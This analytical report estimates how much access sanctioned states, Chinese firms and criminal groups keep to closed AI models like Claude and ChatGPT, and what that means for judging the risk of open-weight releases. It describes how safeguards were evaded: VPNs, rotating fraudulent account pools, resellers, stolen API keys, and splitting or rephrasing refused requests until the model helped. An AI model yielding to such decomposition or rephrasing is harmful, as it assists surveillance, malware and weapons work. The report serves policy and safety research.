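Other explanations are possible. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an account may be banned after a check for several reasons, including that the user created it in an unsupported location. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and then emigrated could be banned for that reason, and so could someone who used Claude during a visit home. This wouldn't explain every case if the users' reports are accurate, but outsiders can't see the signals Anthropic used. The Chinese passports that passed are evidence against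 a blanket ban on Chinese citizens, but a passport from an unsupported country could still count against a user in combination with other signals.

The complaints come from people who chose to post about losing their accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do show that people who pose little risk can lose access too, which wouldn't be clear from a count of blocked accounts. If Anthropic closes the accounts of a hundred Russian emigrants and one intelligence officer, 101 people lose access, but the effect on risk depends almost entirely on the officer.

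### Vetted access to the strongest models

The rules described so far exclude particular groups and admit everyone else, but providers have limited some of the most capable models to selected customers. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to partners in a programme called Glasswing. It names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. This arrangement left out legitimate users, such as hospitals outside the programme, as well as North Korean state hackers, though for different reasons.

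Vetting can also change what a customer may do with a model. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to do defensive work that the normal safeguards might block. A verified user may then get more help than an unverified user of the same model. In the formula from the previous section, the verified user has a higher *c*, the chance of success with the closed model, because the model refuses fewer requests.

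These programmes complicate the argument that a closed model can already do what an open release would do. Suppose a newly released open model would give an attacker a 45% chance of success. With the closed models they can already use, a vetted partner has a 50% chance and an ordinary account holder has a 35% chance. A barred actor has only an older open model, which gives a 20% chance. The release adds nothing for the partner, 10 percentage points for the account holder and 25 for the barred actor. A developer who compared the release with the partner's model would report no marginal risk, although the release would improve almost everyone else's chances of success. For most actors, the release should be compared with the best closed model on general sale.

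Governments can also cut off people who already have access to a model. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Users in countries allied to the US lost access, as did Americans, whom the government had not meant to exclude. Techzine suggested that identity checks might allow the models to return. Anthropic says Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

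For a few weeks, nobody could use Fable 5, regardless of nationality, employer or past conduct. An open-weight release in that period would have had a different baseline from the same release a month later. The difference matters little for lasting risks, since published weights remain available for years, but it is a reason to give a date with any claim about what closed models already provide.

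### Checks on people who rent computing power

A barred actor without the hardware to run a large open-weight model can rent computers from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

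The department had not made the proposed rule final by the end of 2025, so it was not binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 presidential order on AI, which was the basis for the rule's reporting duty. Sanctions law still bars cloud companies from knowingly renting computers to listed parties.

The proposal concerned customers who rent computers to run software of their choice. Checking them would do little to stop someone from opening a chatbot account, but it could make an open-weight model harder to use. It would therefore mainly lower *m*, an actor's chance of success with the new release, rather than *q*, its usable access to the closed model. It would have no effect on a government with its own data centres or anyone who rents from a provider outside US jurisdiction.

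### How the layers fall on different actors

The table shows how the written rules apply to ten kinds of actor, whether or not providers succeed in enforcing them. The ownership and identity columns refer to Anthropic's rules. "Supported" means supported by all three providers, and "vetted access" means a programme that admits only selected partners.

| Actor | US sanctions | Country lists | Ownership and employment | Identity check, if there is one | Vetted access |
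|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned hacking unit in an unsupported country | Barred | Barred | Barred | May expose a member who uses real documents | Barred |
| Student in Iran | Mostly barred, with exceptions | Barred | No separate bar | May lead to a ban | Barred |
| Student in China | Not barred | Barred | No separate bar | May lead to a ban | Barred |
| Russian citizen in New Zealand with a local employer | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred | Some users report bans | Barred |
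| Employee of an unlisted Chinese company, working in a supported country | Not barred | Not barred | Barred | Does not reveal the employer | Barred |
| Singapore firm that an unlisted Chinese company owns by 60% | Not barred | Not barred | Barred | A personal ID does not reveal the owner | Barred |
| Covert employee of a sanctioned agency, living in a supported country | Barred, but hard to recognise | Not barred | Barred if the agency is in an unsupported region, but hard to recognise | May pass | Barred |
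| Sanctioned businessman in a supported country | Barred | Not barred | Depends on his employer and companies | May reveal his name | Barred |
| Unlisted criminal in a supported country | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred | May pass | Barred |
| Selected partner company in a supported country | Not barred | Not barred | Not barred | Should pass | Admitted |

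## How much access do barred actors still get?

Many barred people and companies use closed models anyway. Some go through a foreign subsidiary or a cloud company that offers the same models. Others buy from resellers, open accounts under false details or steal another customer's key. The evidence on how often this works is mostly totals, such as accounts closed and messages exchanged, and most of the detailed figures come from one provider, Anthropic. These totals don't directly measure *q*, the share of the time a barred actor has a working route.

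### Banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans. The figures spread in the Chinese press in October. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) traces them to the July 23 update of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, where the company publishes its enforcement statistics.

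Earlier versions of the hub give much lower totals. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and in August 2025 it reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a programming site, quotes the hub's figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

The jump in 2026 doesn't show whether barred actors had more access or less. Anthropic may have become better at catching them, or resellers may have opened more accounts to replace the ones they lost. The 2026 figure may also include more kinds of ban, since the hub's two 2025 versions mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the January 2026 version adds breaches of Anthropic's terms and of its supported-regions policy.

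The total therefore mixes scammers with students in Shanghai, resellers' disposable accounts and people whom Anthropic banned by mistake. *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude bans published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a user in mainland China who had prepared for more than a year for a ban over their location. Anthropic instead closed the account because its system classified the user as under 18.

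State-linked actors are probably behind a very small share of the 11.4 million accounts. According to Huxiu, Anthropic wrote in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for trying to copy Claude's abilities. Even 100,000 such accounts would be less than 1% of the total. The operators Anthropic has named are companies rather than hacking units.

The appeals are better evidence of mistakes than of evasion. About one in ten succeeded, roughly triple the rate of about 3% in the previous half-year, though 凤凰网 calls them almost useless because the other nine fail. Users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans, and someone who lives in an unsupported region or has a spare account has little reason to try. Some wrongly banned users surely gave up too, so 42,000 is a minimum for the number of mistakes.

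### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted what these customers paid before it limited or ended their access.

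An amended filing on November 2 repeated the estimate and put total revenue for the nine months at $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At 5% to 7% of that total, the customers in breach therefore paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

This figure is more useful for judging access than the number of bans, because it excludes free accounts and gives more weight to a company that runs coding agents all day than to a thousand people who chat now and then. It also shows that many rule-breakers kept their access long enough to spend a great deal of money.

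But the filing doesn't identify the customers or the rules they broke. Huxiu assumes that a considerable part of the money comes from Chinese users, which is plausible, but Anthropic has published no breakdown. The figure includes revenue from people who were never barred, such as scammers in supported countries. It excludes revenue from barred customers Anthropic hasn't caught, and probably from most use of stolen keys, because Anthropic bills the legitimate customer. The true revenue from barred actors could therefore be lower or higher than the estimate.

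EconoTimes adds that Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026 and expects the share to shrink, although some users may return through replacement accounts. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that third parties have circumvented its controls and that it has voluntarily disclosed cases in which it did not comply with the rules itself.

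### Campaigns to copy Claude

The best evidence of how much access a determined organisation can get comes from Chinese AI companies that are barred from Claude and that Anthropic accuses of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) is the original source of the widely repeated figures of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

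The campaigns that Anthropic described seven months later were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
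| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. This is better evidence about *q* than the 11.4 million bans, because it shows that a company could lose thousands of accounts with little interruption.

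MiniMax also had ample access to Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Barred companies could therefore use new versions of Claude as well as old ones.

Outsiders can't check these attributions. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls that would hold them back. For estimating access, though, exactly who ran the fraudulent accounts matters less than that so much of their traffic got through. The volume would be the same even if Anthropic had mistaken one Chinese company for another.

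The campaigns also reached some models more easily than others. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area. It gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which only selected customers can use. The restrictions may work, or the companies may have been getting enough from the models on general sale.

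### Subsidiaries, cloud services and resellers

Large companies can sometimes get access without false accounts. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites July reports that Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, and TikTok's parent ByteDance had reached Claude partly through overseas entities and cloud services. A subsidiary abroad may hold a real contract and pay its own bills, so its use would look like any other customer's until Anthropic learned who owned it.

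Smaller users can turn to resellers. A June 2026 WIRED investigation, as summarised by Huxiu, found Claude accounts for sale on online marketplaces and messaging apps, as well as services that pass on requests from users in China. After Anthropic introduced identity checks, some sellers advertised accounts that they said had already passed.

The resale market may be very large, but estimates of its size are weak. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resell AI access, and that China has tens of thousands of resellers. IANS took its account from the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, which drew on the US outlet The Information. The building is in Haidian, a district full of technology companies, so it isn't representative of the country. The report also describes resellers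 that set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found state-sponsored and criminal groups seeking anonymous, high-volume access to premium models. One China-linked group used software that pools accounts from several providers, and another tried to automate opening paid accounts. Google doesn't report how often such attempts succeeded or how long the access lasted.

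Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few could also have had harmful uses. The company concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". The count covers only efforts Anthropic could recognise, and nobody knows how many other institutions tried to gain access and failed.

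### What a buyer gives up

A reseller can read everything that passes between the buyer and the provider. According to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought such transcripts. Anthropic also says that MiniMax runs a reselling service through a shell company that hides the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect the conversations.

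The buyer may not get the advertised model. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but it sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Claude login details to sell to other resellers. A hacking unit that bought from this group would have got worse answers than it paid for and exposed its own computers to criminals.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. The affected customers included a user who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, and an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency. Neither had to get past any check, and both showed their work to an American company without knowing it.

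Because of these secret transfers, someone who judged DeepSeek's model by its service's answers that summer may sometimes have been judging Claude. DeepSeek's weights wouldn't perform as well on that person's own computer. The person would then overestimate *o*, the chance of success with an earlier open model in the formula, and so underestimate what a new release could add.

Direct access also exposes users' identities. In the February cases, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. A company that wants training data may not care much about being identified, but an intelligence service probably does.

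### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. A thief who has the key can use the model under the customer's name and at the customer's expense until someone notices. Anthropic reports that criminals now steal these keys to use and to sell, and that resellers also rely on stolen keys.

The clearest criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. During several break-ins, the attackers found keys to AI services among the victims' files. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker who targeted European parties and media used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign, switching between them and hiding the campaign's requests among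 the owners' normal ones.

In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal stole keys for several providers' models from a company that sells AI services. The criminal then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, using more than a dozen approaches that all failed. As in the other cases, the stolen keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and nobody broke into Anthropic's own systems.

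Anthropic doesn't say whether these people were barred from Claude. Some may have been able to buy an account but preferred one that was free and would be traced to somebody else. Their cases are still relevant because a stolen key works the same way for a barred actor. They also show that access through a stolen key can last for weeks, though Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and most stolen keys may stop working sooner.

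### Why counting accounts doesn't give *q*

A group can be banned far more often than another and have far less access. Suppose one group uses 12 accounts in a year, each lasting a month, and replaces each one immediately. It has access nearly all the time and receives 12 bans. Another group opens a new account every day and loses it after two hours. It has access about 8% of the time and receives 365 bans.

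For an actor that uses one route at a time, *q* depends on how long a route lasts and how long it takes to find the next one:

*q = average life of a route ÷ (average life + average time to replace it)*

If finding a replacement takes a day, *q* is about 0.95 for a stolen key that lasts three weeks and about 0.08 for an account that lasts two hours. Both lifetimes resemble real cases. Huxiu reports that Anthropic banned some of the accounts involved in copying within two hours of when the copying began.

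Ordinary users in China report an even wider range of outcomes. Huxiu describes a paying customer whose new account lasted one minute, and another user whose three accounts still worked even though the computer was set to Shanghai time and Claude's saved notes placed the user in mainland China. People chose to post these stories online, so they don't show how the average user fares.

An actor can also keep several routes open. If each route works half the time and they fail independently, two give access 75% of the time and four about 94%. But routes often fail together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group, and one reseller's customers may all lose access on the same day.

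The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the amount of use. In ten days, Zhipu put about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts, or roughly 2,800 per account. Moonshot had a network of 5,380 accounts and relayed almost 300,000 requests in another ten-day period, an average of about 56 per account. Using a few accounts heavily is cheaper, but repetitive, high-volume traffic is one of the signs Anthropic looks for.

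### A rough estimate

No one has measured *q* for any type of barred actor. The cases support only rough values, which apply to the middle of 2026, before Anthropic had finished expanding its enforcement:

| Actor and model | Rough *q* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded organisation, models on general sale | 0.9 or higher | Alibaba lost thousands of accounts and quickly switched to others |
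| Individual or small group that buys from resellers, models on general sale | 0.5 to 0.9 | There are many sellers, but accounts last anything from a minute to years |
| Group that won't let a provider or reseller see its work | Near 0 for that work | Every known route exposes the requests to someone |
| Any barred actor, models for selected customers only | Near 0 | The reported attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |

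A state hacking unit could belong in the first row or the third, depending on how much risk of exposure it will accept. The second row is the least certain because there is little evidence of either people who tried to buy access and failed or users who were never detected.

The assumption of no access is therefore wrong for many barred actors. In the earlier example, an open-weight release raises an actor's chance of success by 0.10 if the actor has no access to the closed model, by 0.05 if *q* is 0.5, and by only 0.01 if *q* is 0.9.

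Those figures assume that the barred actor's access is as good as a normal account. If a reseller supplies a weaker model, or the actor leaves out sensitive details because a stranger might read them, the chance of success with the closed model might fall from 0.35 to 0.25. The release would add about 0.055 even with *q* at 0.9. The quality of access can therefore matter more than how often the actor has it.

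Even short-lived access can be enough for a short task. Anthropic describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory.

Providers already hold some of the records needed for a better estimate. Anthropic presumably knows when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts and when the traffic resumed through the second, but it has published only that the switch was quick. If providers grouped accounts by operator and reported how long each route and each gap between routes lasted, outsiders could calculate *q* for the actors who were caught.

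Estimating it for the others would take a different kind of test. With a provider's permission, researchers could try to get and keep access from an unsupported region for several months, recording each day whether they had a working route, which model answered and what access cost. Tracking resale prices would be cheaper but give a rougher indication. If new enforcement made access scarce, resold accounts should become more expensive relative to the official price.

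## What do takedowns of state-linked accounts show?

Takedowns are the better evidence of whether hacking units and propaganda offices have access to closed models. Almost nothing can be learned from account totals, because these groups are a tiny share of any provider's users. In a takedown, a provider closes the accounts it has tied to one malicious operation. Providers describe some of these operations in public threat reports.

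In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced the first takedown of state-linked accounts, which belonged to five groups that they tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mainly used the accounts to look up information, translate documents and fix code, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them little beyond what non-AI tools already offered. By 2026, some state-linked groups were handing whole stages of an operation to AI agents, models that carry out many steps with little supervision.

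The baseline for marginal risk is the set of tools an actor would have without an open-weight release. A takedown can be a reason to include a closed model in that baseline, because it shows that the actor had access to the model, or to exclude it, because the takedown ends that access.

### How a provider makes a threat report

The provider first has to notice the activity. Anthropic found most of the influence campaigns in its September 2026 report through its own monitoring. Requests to Claude for help planning a campaign contain signs of it, so Anthropic may notice the campaign before the public sees any of it. Anthropic also received a tip about one operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and a warning from OpenAI about a repeat offender in Kenya.

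Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts. Three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but their staff repeatedly told Claude their employers and job titles. Anthropic checked those details against public sources.

Providers state how confident they are in an attribution, but that confidence often applies to only part of it. Anthropic has low confidence that a person who used Claude to recruit Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer, but it is more certain that the work served the Chinese government. Whether the person was a contractor or an officer matters for access, because a contractor may be able to open accounts that an intelligence agency could not open in its own name.

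The provider then bans the accounts it can link to the operation and adjusts its detection systems to recognise similar behaviour. It may also send account names, web addresses and other identifying details to governments and other companies. It publishes only some cases.

Many reports also estimate what the model added. Anthropic calls this uplift and judges it by how much faster, larger or deeper an operation became than it would have been without AI. But in the formula used here, uplift is what a new model adds to the tools an actor already has. If Claude did the work of ten analysts, *c*, the chance of success with the closed model, is probably well above the chance with no model. It could still be no higher than *o*, the chance with an open model the actor could have downloaded.

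Anthropic and OpenAI also rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six.

### Russia

The most serious Russian case is an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

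The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its hacking tools and rebuilt any that had been caught. According to Anthropic, the human operators stepped in mainly to refine these automated routines, and campaigns of this size would previously have required a team. Anthropic reports no refusals and doesn't disclose how long the group had access, but the group spent several days studying one stolen drone system, so its use went beyond a brief trial.

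A second case involved an operator in the Central African Republic whom Anthropic ties to an influence unit under Russian foreign intelligence. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian stories for a local radio station and to draft contracts that required its staff to be loyal to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic rates the campaign's reach as Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day.

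Employees and contractors of Russian state media used four more accounts to translate, rewrite and package news. Anthropic concludes that Claude let one staff member produce far more than they could have without it. The outlets already had audiences, though, so they did not depend on Claude to reach people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that posts on social media. The users had ChatGPT translate and write material for Rybar's own channels and for social media accounts with no visible connection to it. They sometimes had it write batches of short comments. Accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world then posted these comments on X and Telegram.

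Results varied widely across the scams and influence campaigns that OpenAI described in February. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

Other uses look like office work. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods that trade controls kept from Russia. The buyers were probably Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that such cases are hard to catch because each request, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, seems ordinary. Refusals would have done little to hinder this user, so the main obstacle was Anthropic's regional block, which the user avoided with a VPN.

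### Iran

The three propaganda bodies that inadvertently revealed their identities to Anthropic used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and fictional personas, and to adapt government material for foreign audiences. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. It found some of the content on several platforms, mainly on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and rated its reach as Category Three.

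Two other units, which Anthropic ties with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, used 16 accounts to build surveillance software. One analysed about 155,000 posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of the software requests.

Similarly, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian operator, but refused less consistently when the operator split the work into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. An analyst who measured *c* with direct requests would therefore underestimate what this operator could get from Claude.

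Google has also found Iranian users on its models. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises the company's September threat report, in which the Iranian group APT42 used Gemini and other AI tools to find targets' email addresses, research the targets and translate messages meant to deceive them. A weaker model may do these tasks nearly as well.

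Another actor, which Anthropic links to Iran, already had a list of targets and used Claude to build an automated tool that added public information about them. The tool profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic concluded that Claude sped up the collection and analysis. The actor also used Claude to make its malware harder to recognise. Anthropic reports no refusals and doesn't disclose how long the actor had access.

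### North Korea

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose users were developing malware. It could not establish from its own evidence that the users worked for North Korea. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in North Korea, so if they did, they had either bypassed the restriction or worked from another country. Both the users' country and their employer are inferred, which weakens the case as evidence of North Korean access.

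Google's evidence is firmer about who was involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google judged that this gave APT45 a larger and more reliable set of attack tools than it could practically have built without AI. Google doesn't disclose how long this went on or whether the model refused any of the prompts. Still, sending thousands of prompts takes more access than a few occasional successful logins would give.

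This is a gain in scale, which the formula leaves out: APT45 could presumably have analysed any one of these flaws without a model.

A second North Korean group, which Google calls Midnight Neptune, increasingly uses AI throughout its operations to steal cryptocurrency, according to SecurityWeek.

### China

In the clearest example of a refusal, ChatGPT declined to help a user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI linked the user's account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user also had ChatGPT edit progress reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned from these reports that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model.

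The reports described an effort that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also used AI models running on the operators' own computers. ChatGPT refused the planning task, so the account gave the user almost nothing for it, and *c* was close to zero even though the user had access. The account worked normally for editing reports. The refusal evidently didn't lead to an immediate ban, because the user was still bringing reports to ChatGPT for editing after the campaign had begun.

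OpenAI also banned a small group of accounts that probably originated in China and used VPNs. Their users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy, drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts, and asked about American individuals and the locations of federal buildings.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups that used VPNs to get around the block on China. The first was probably the social media team of a private company working for provincial governments. It wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices. It also asked for personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write. The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its members used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked.

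Neither campaign attracted much attention. OpenAI doesn't know why the operators chose an American model over a Chinese one. ChatGPT may have been better for the task, or they may just have been used to it. The reason matters for the baseline because if a Chinese model would have done equally well, losing ChatGPT hardly hindered these operators.

Anthropic banned accounts connected to a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual teaching colleagues to use AI for this work. In one of these cases, Claude complied over many sessions. In another, it refused to compile a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that an actor failed to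 get help.

It is harder to tell who employs the hackers in Chinese cases. Anthropic investigated an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. One of their automated projects found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic identified two of the hackers as undergraduates, but it named no agency behind the group and did not say the operation was certainly state-run.

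Google describes several groups linked to China. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from. UNC2814 posed as a security expert to get help looking for flaws in routers and other devices. According to SecurityWeek, by September APT24 was using Gemini in every phase of its hacking and for propaganda.

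### More automation in Google's late-2026 reports

Google's 2026 reports describe a quick change in how attackers use AI. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving them and developing malware. According to SecurityWeek, the September report includes state-linked groups that were trying to build agents for attacks, including a Chinese group working on a system to automate breaking into networks and the steps that follow.

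In November Google reported that one automated system had exploited software flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Developers had already released fixes, so the system worked against organisations that had not installed them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attacks use no groundbreaking methods but exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale (quoted in Mancini, 2026, *Google*).

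These findings are evidence of how much harm an actor could do with a capable model, but much weaker evidence of who can access a closed one. Google Threat Intelligence Group based the November report on misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools, so an autonomous attack may have used a closed model, an open one or several at once. If agents can now do more of the work, access to any good enough model is more useful to an attacker, and so is an open-weight release that gives one to an attacker who has none.

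### Two readings of a takedown

On the first reading, a takedown proves that the group had access to a closed model. GTG-20006 used Claude despite the block on Russia, and APT45 sent thousands of prompts even though North Korea is not on any major provider's list of supported countries. An analyst who assumed that such groups had no access would have overstated what an open release could add for these two.

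On the second reading, the provider has just cut off the actor's access to the model, so the actor may use a new open-weight release for its next project instead.

Each reading can be true of the same actor at different times. What matters for *q*, the actor's usable access, is how long the actor worked before the ban and how soon it came back. What matters for the harm is also how much of the project was finished by then. The published cases give fragments of this information:

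| Case | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virus researchers access to Claude | Served dozens of researchers | Operator returned within days |
| Russian freelancers building software for attack drones | Opened accounts by early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May | Not reported |
| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Not reported |
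| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Designed a national surveillance system | System keeps running without Claude |
| Missile engineers in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket | Already had simulation tools that work offline |

All five cases come from Anthropic. Not all of the people involved worked for a state. Anthropic concluded that the drone builders were freelancers, although they claimed Russian government funding. Such cases are still useful because these people faced the same detection systems as a state-linked group would.

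The drone builders had their accounts for at least several months before Anthropic's investigation ended. They used most of the accounts for ordinary freelance work, so Anthropic had little reason to suspect them at first. A patient intelligence service could do the same deliberately. The bird flu researcher also had weeks of access, but only to some of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning, so long access to a weak model may be less useful than an hour with a strong one.

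**Return under new accounts.** The virus research platform is the best-documented case of an operator returning after a ban. The platform gave researchers at civilian and military institutions in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve a way to reach Claude through computers in the US. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the linked accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new names. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partner services that keep no record of customers' requests.

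The filters had blocked the original request, which concerned experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. After the operator returned, Claude helped edit write-ups of the same research. The ban caused only a short interruption. The filters and the wording of the requests had more influence on what help the researchers received.

**Some work was finished before the ban.** In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but could not stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local AI model. The system's owners could improve it by replacing that model with a better open-weight model released in the future.

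The engineers in Yemen had made less progress. Their field test seems to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon, so losing Claude may have set them back, though the simulation tools they had already built would have lessened the setback.

How much account bans delay a project depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. Suppose a project needs 30 days of work with a closed model. If each account lasts ten days and takes two days to replace, the team needs three accounts and finishes in 34 days. If each replacement takes 60 days, the same project takes 150 days. If the first account lasts 45 days, the team finishes before the ban.

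The calculation assumes a team can carry its work from one account to the next. Several groups in Anthropic's report kept instructions, target lists and notes in files they reused across sessions, so the assumption seems realistic for them. A team that lost its records each time it lost an account would fall further behind.

An analyst should generally treat a ban as a temporary loss of access, and keep the closed model in the baseline, if the actor is a well-resourced group that can open new accounts in days. A baseline without the closed model is more accurate for a small team that loses its only account in the middle of a long project. Takedown reports seldom give enough detail to tell which case applies, because they usually omit the dates of first use and of any return.

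The baseline should also reflect the closed models that state-linked actors have actually used. Apart from one campaign to copy Claude, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The groups used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which had weaker safeguards in some areas. Timing may be part of the reason, since Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped by August. Even so, these cases don't support the assumption that a state-linked actor can already do whatever the best closed model can do.

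### What the reports leave out

No provider can follow an operation from start to finish. Anthropic acknowledges that once an influence campaign goes live, it can no longer observe the campaign directly and depends on public information and other companies' data. It may also see a group write malware without learning whether the malware worked.

Google has a wider view, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations. But investigators may find signs of AI in an attack without knowing which model the attacker used. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had a tool for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped, but it believed the model was not Gemini. Such a case is evidence of what AI can add to an attack, but not of access to any particular closed model.

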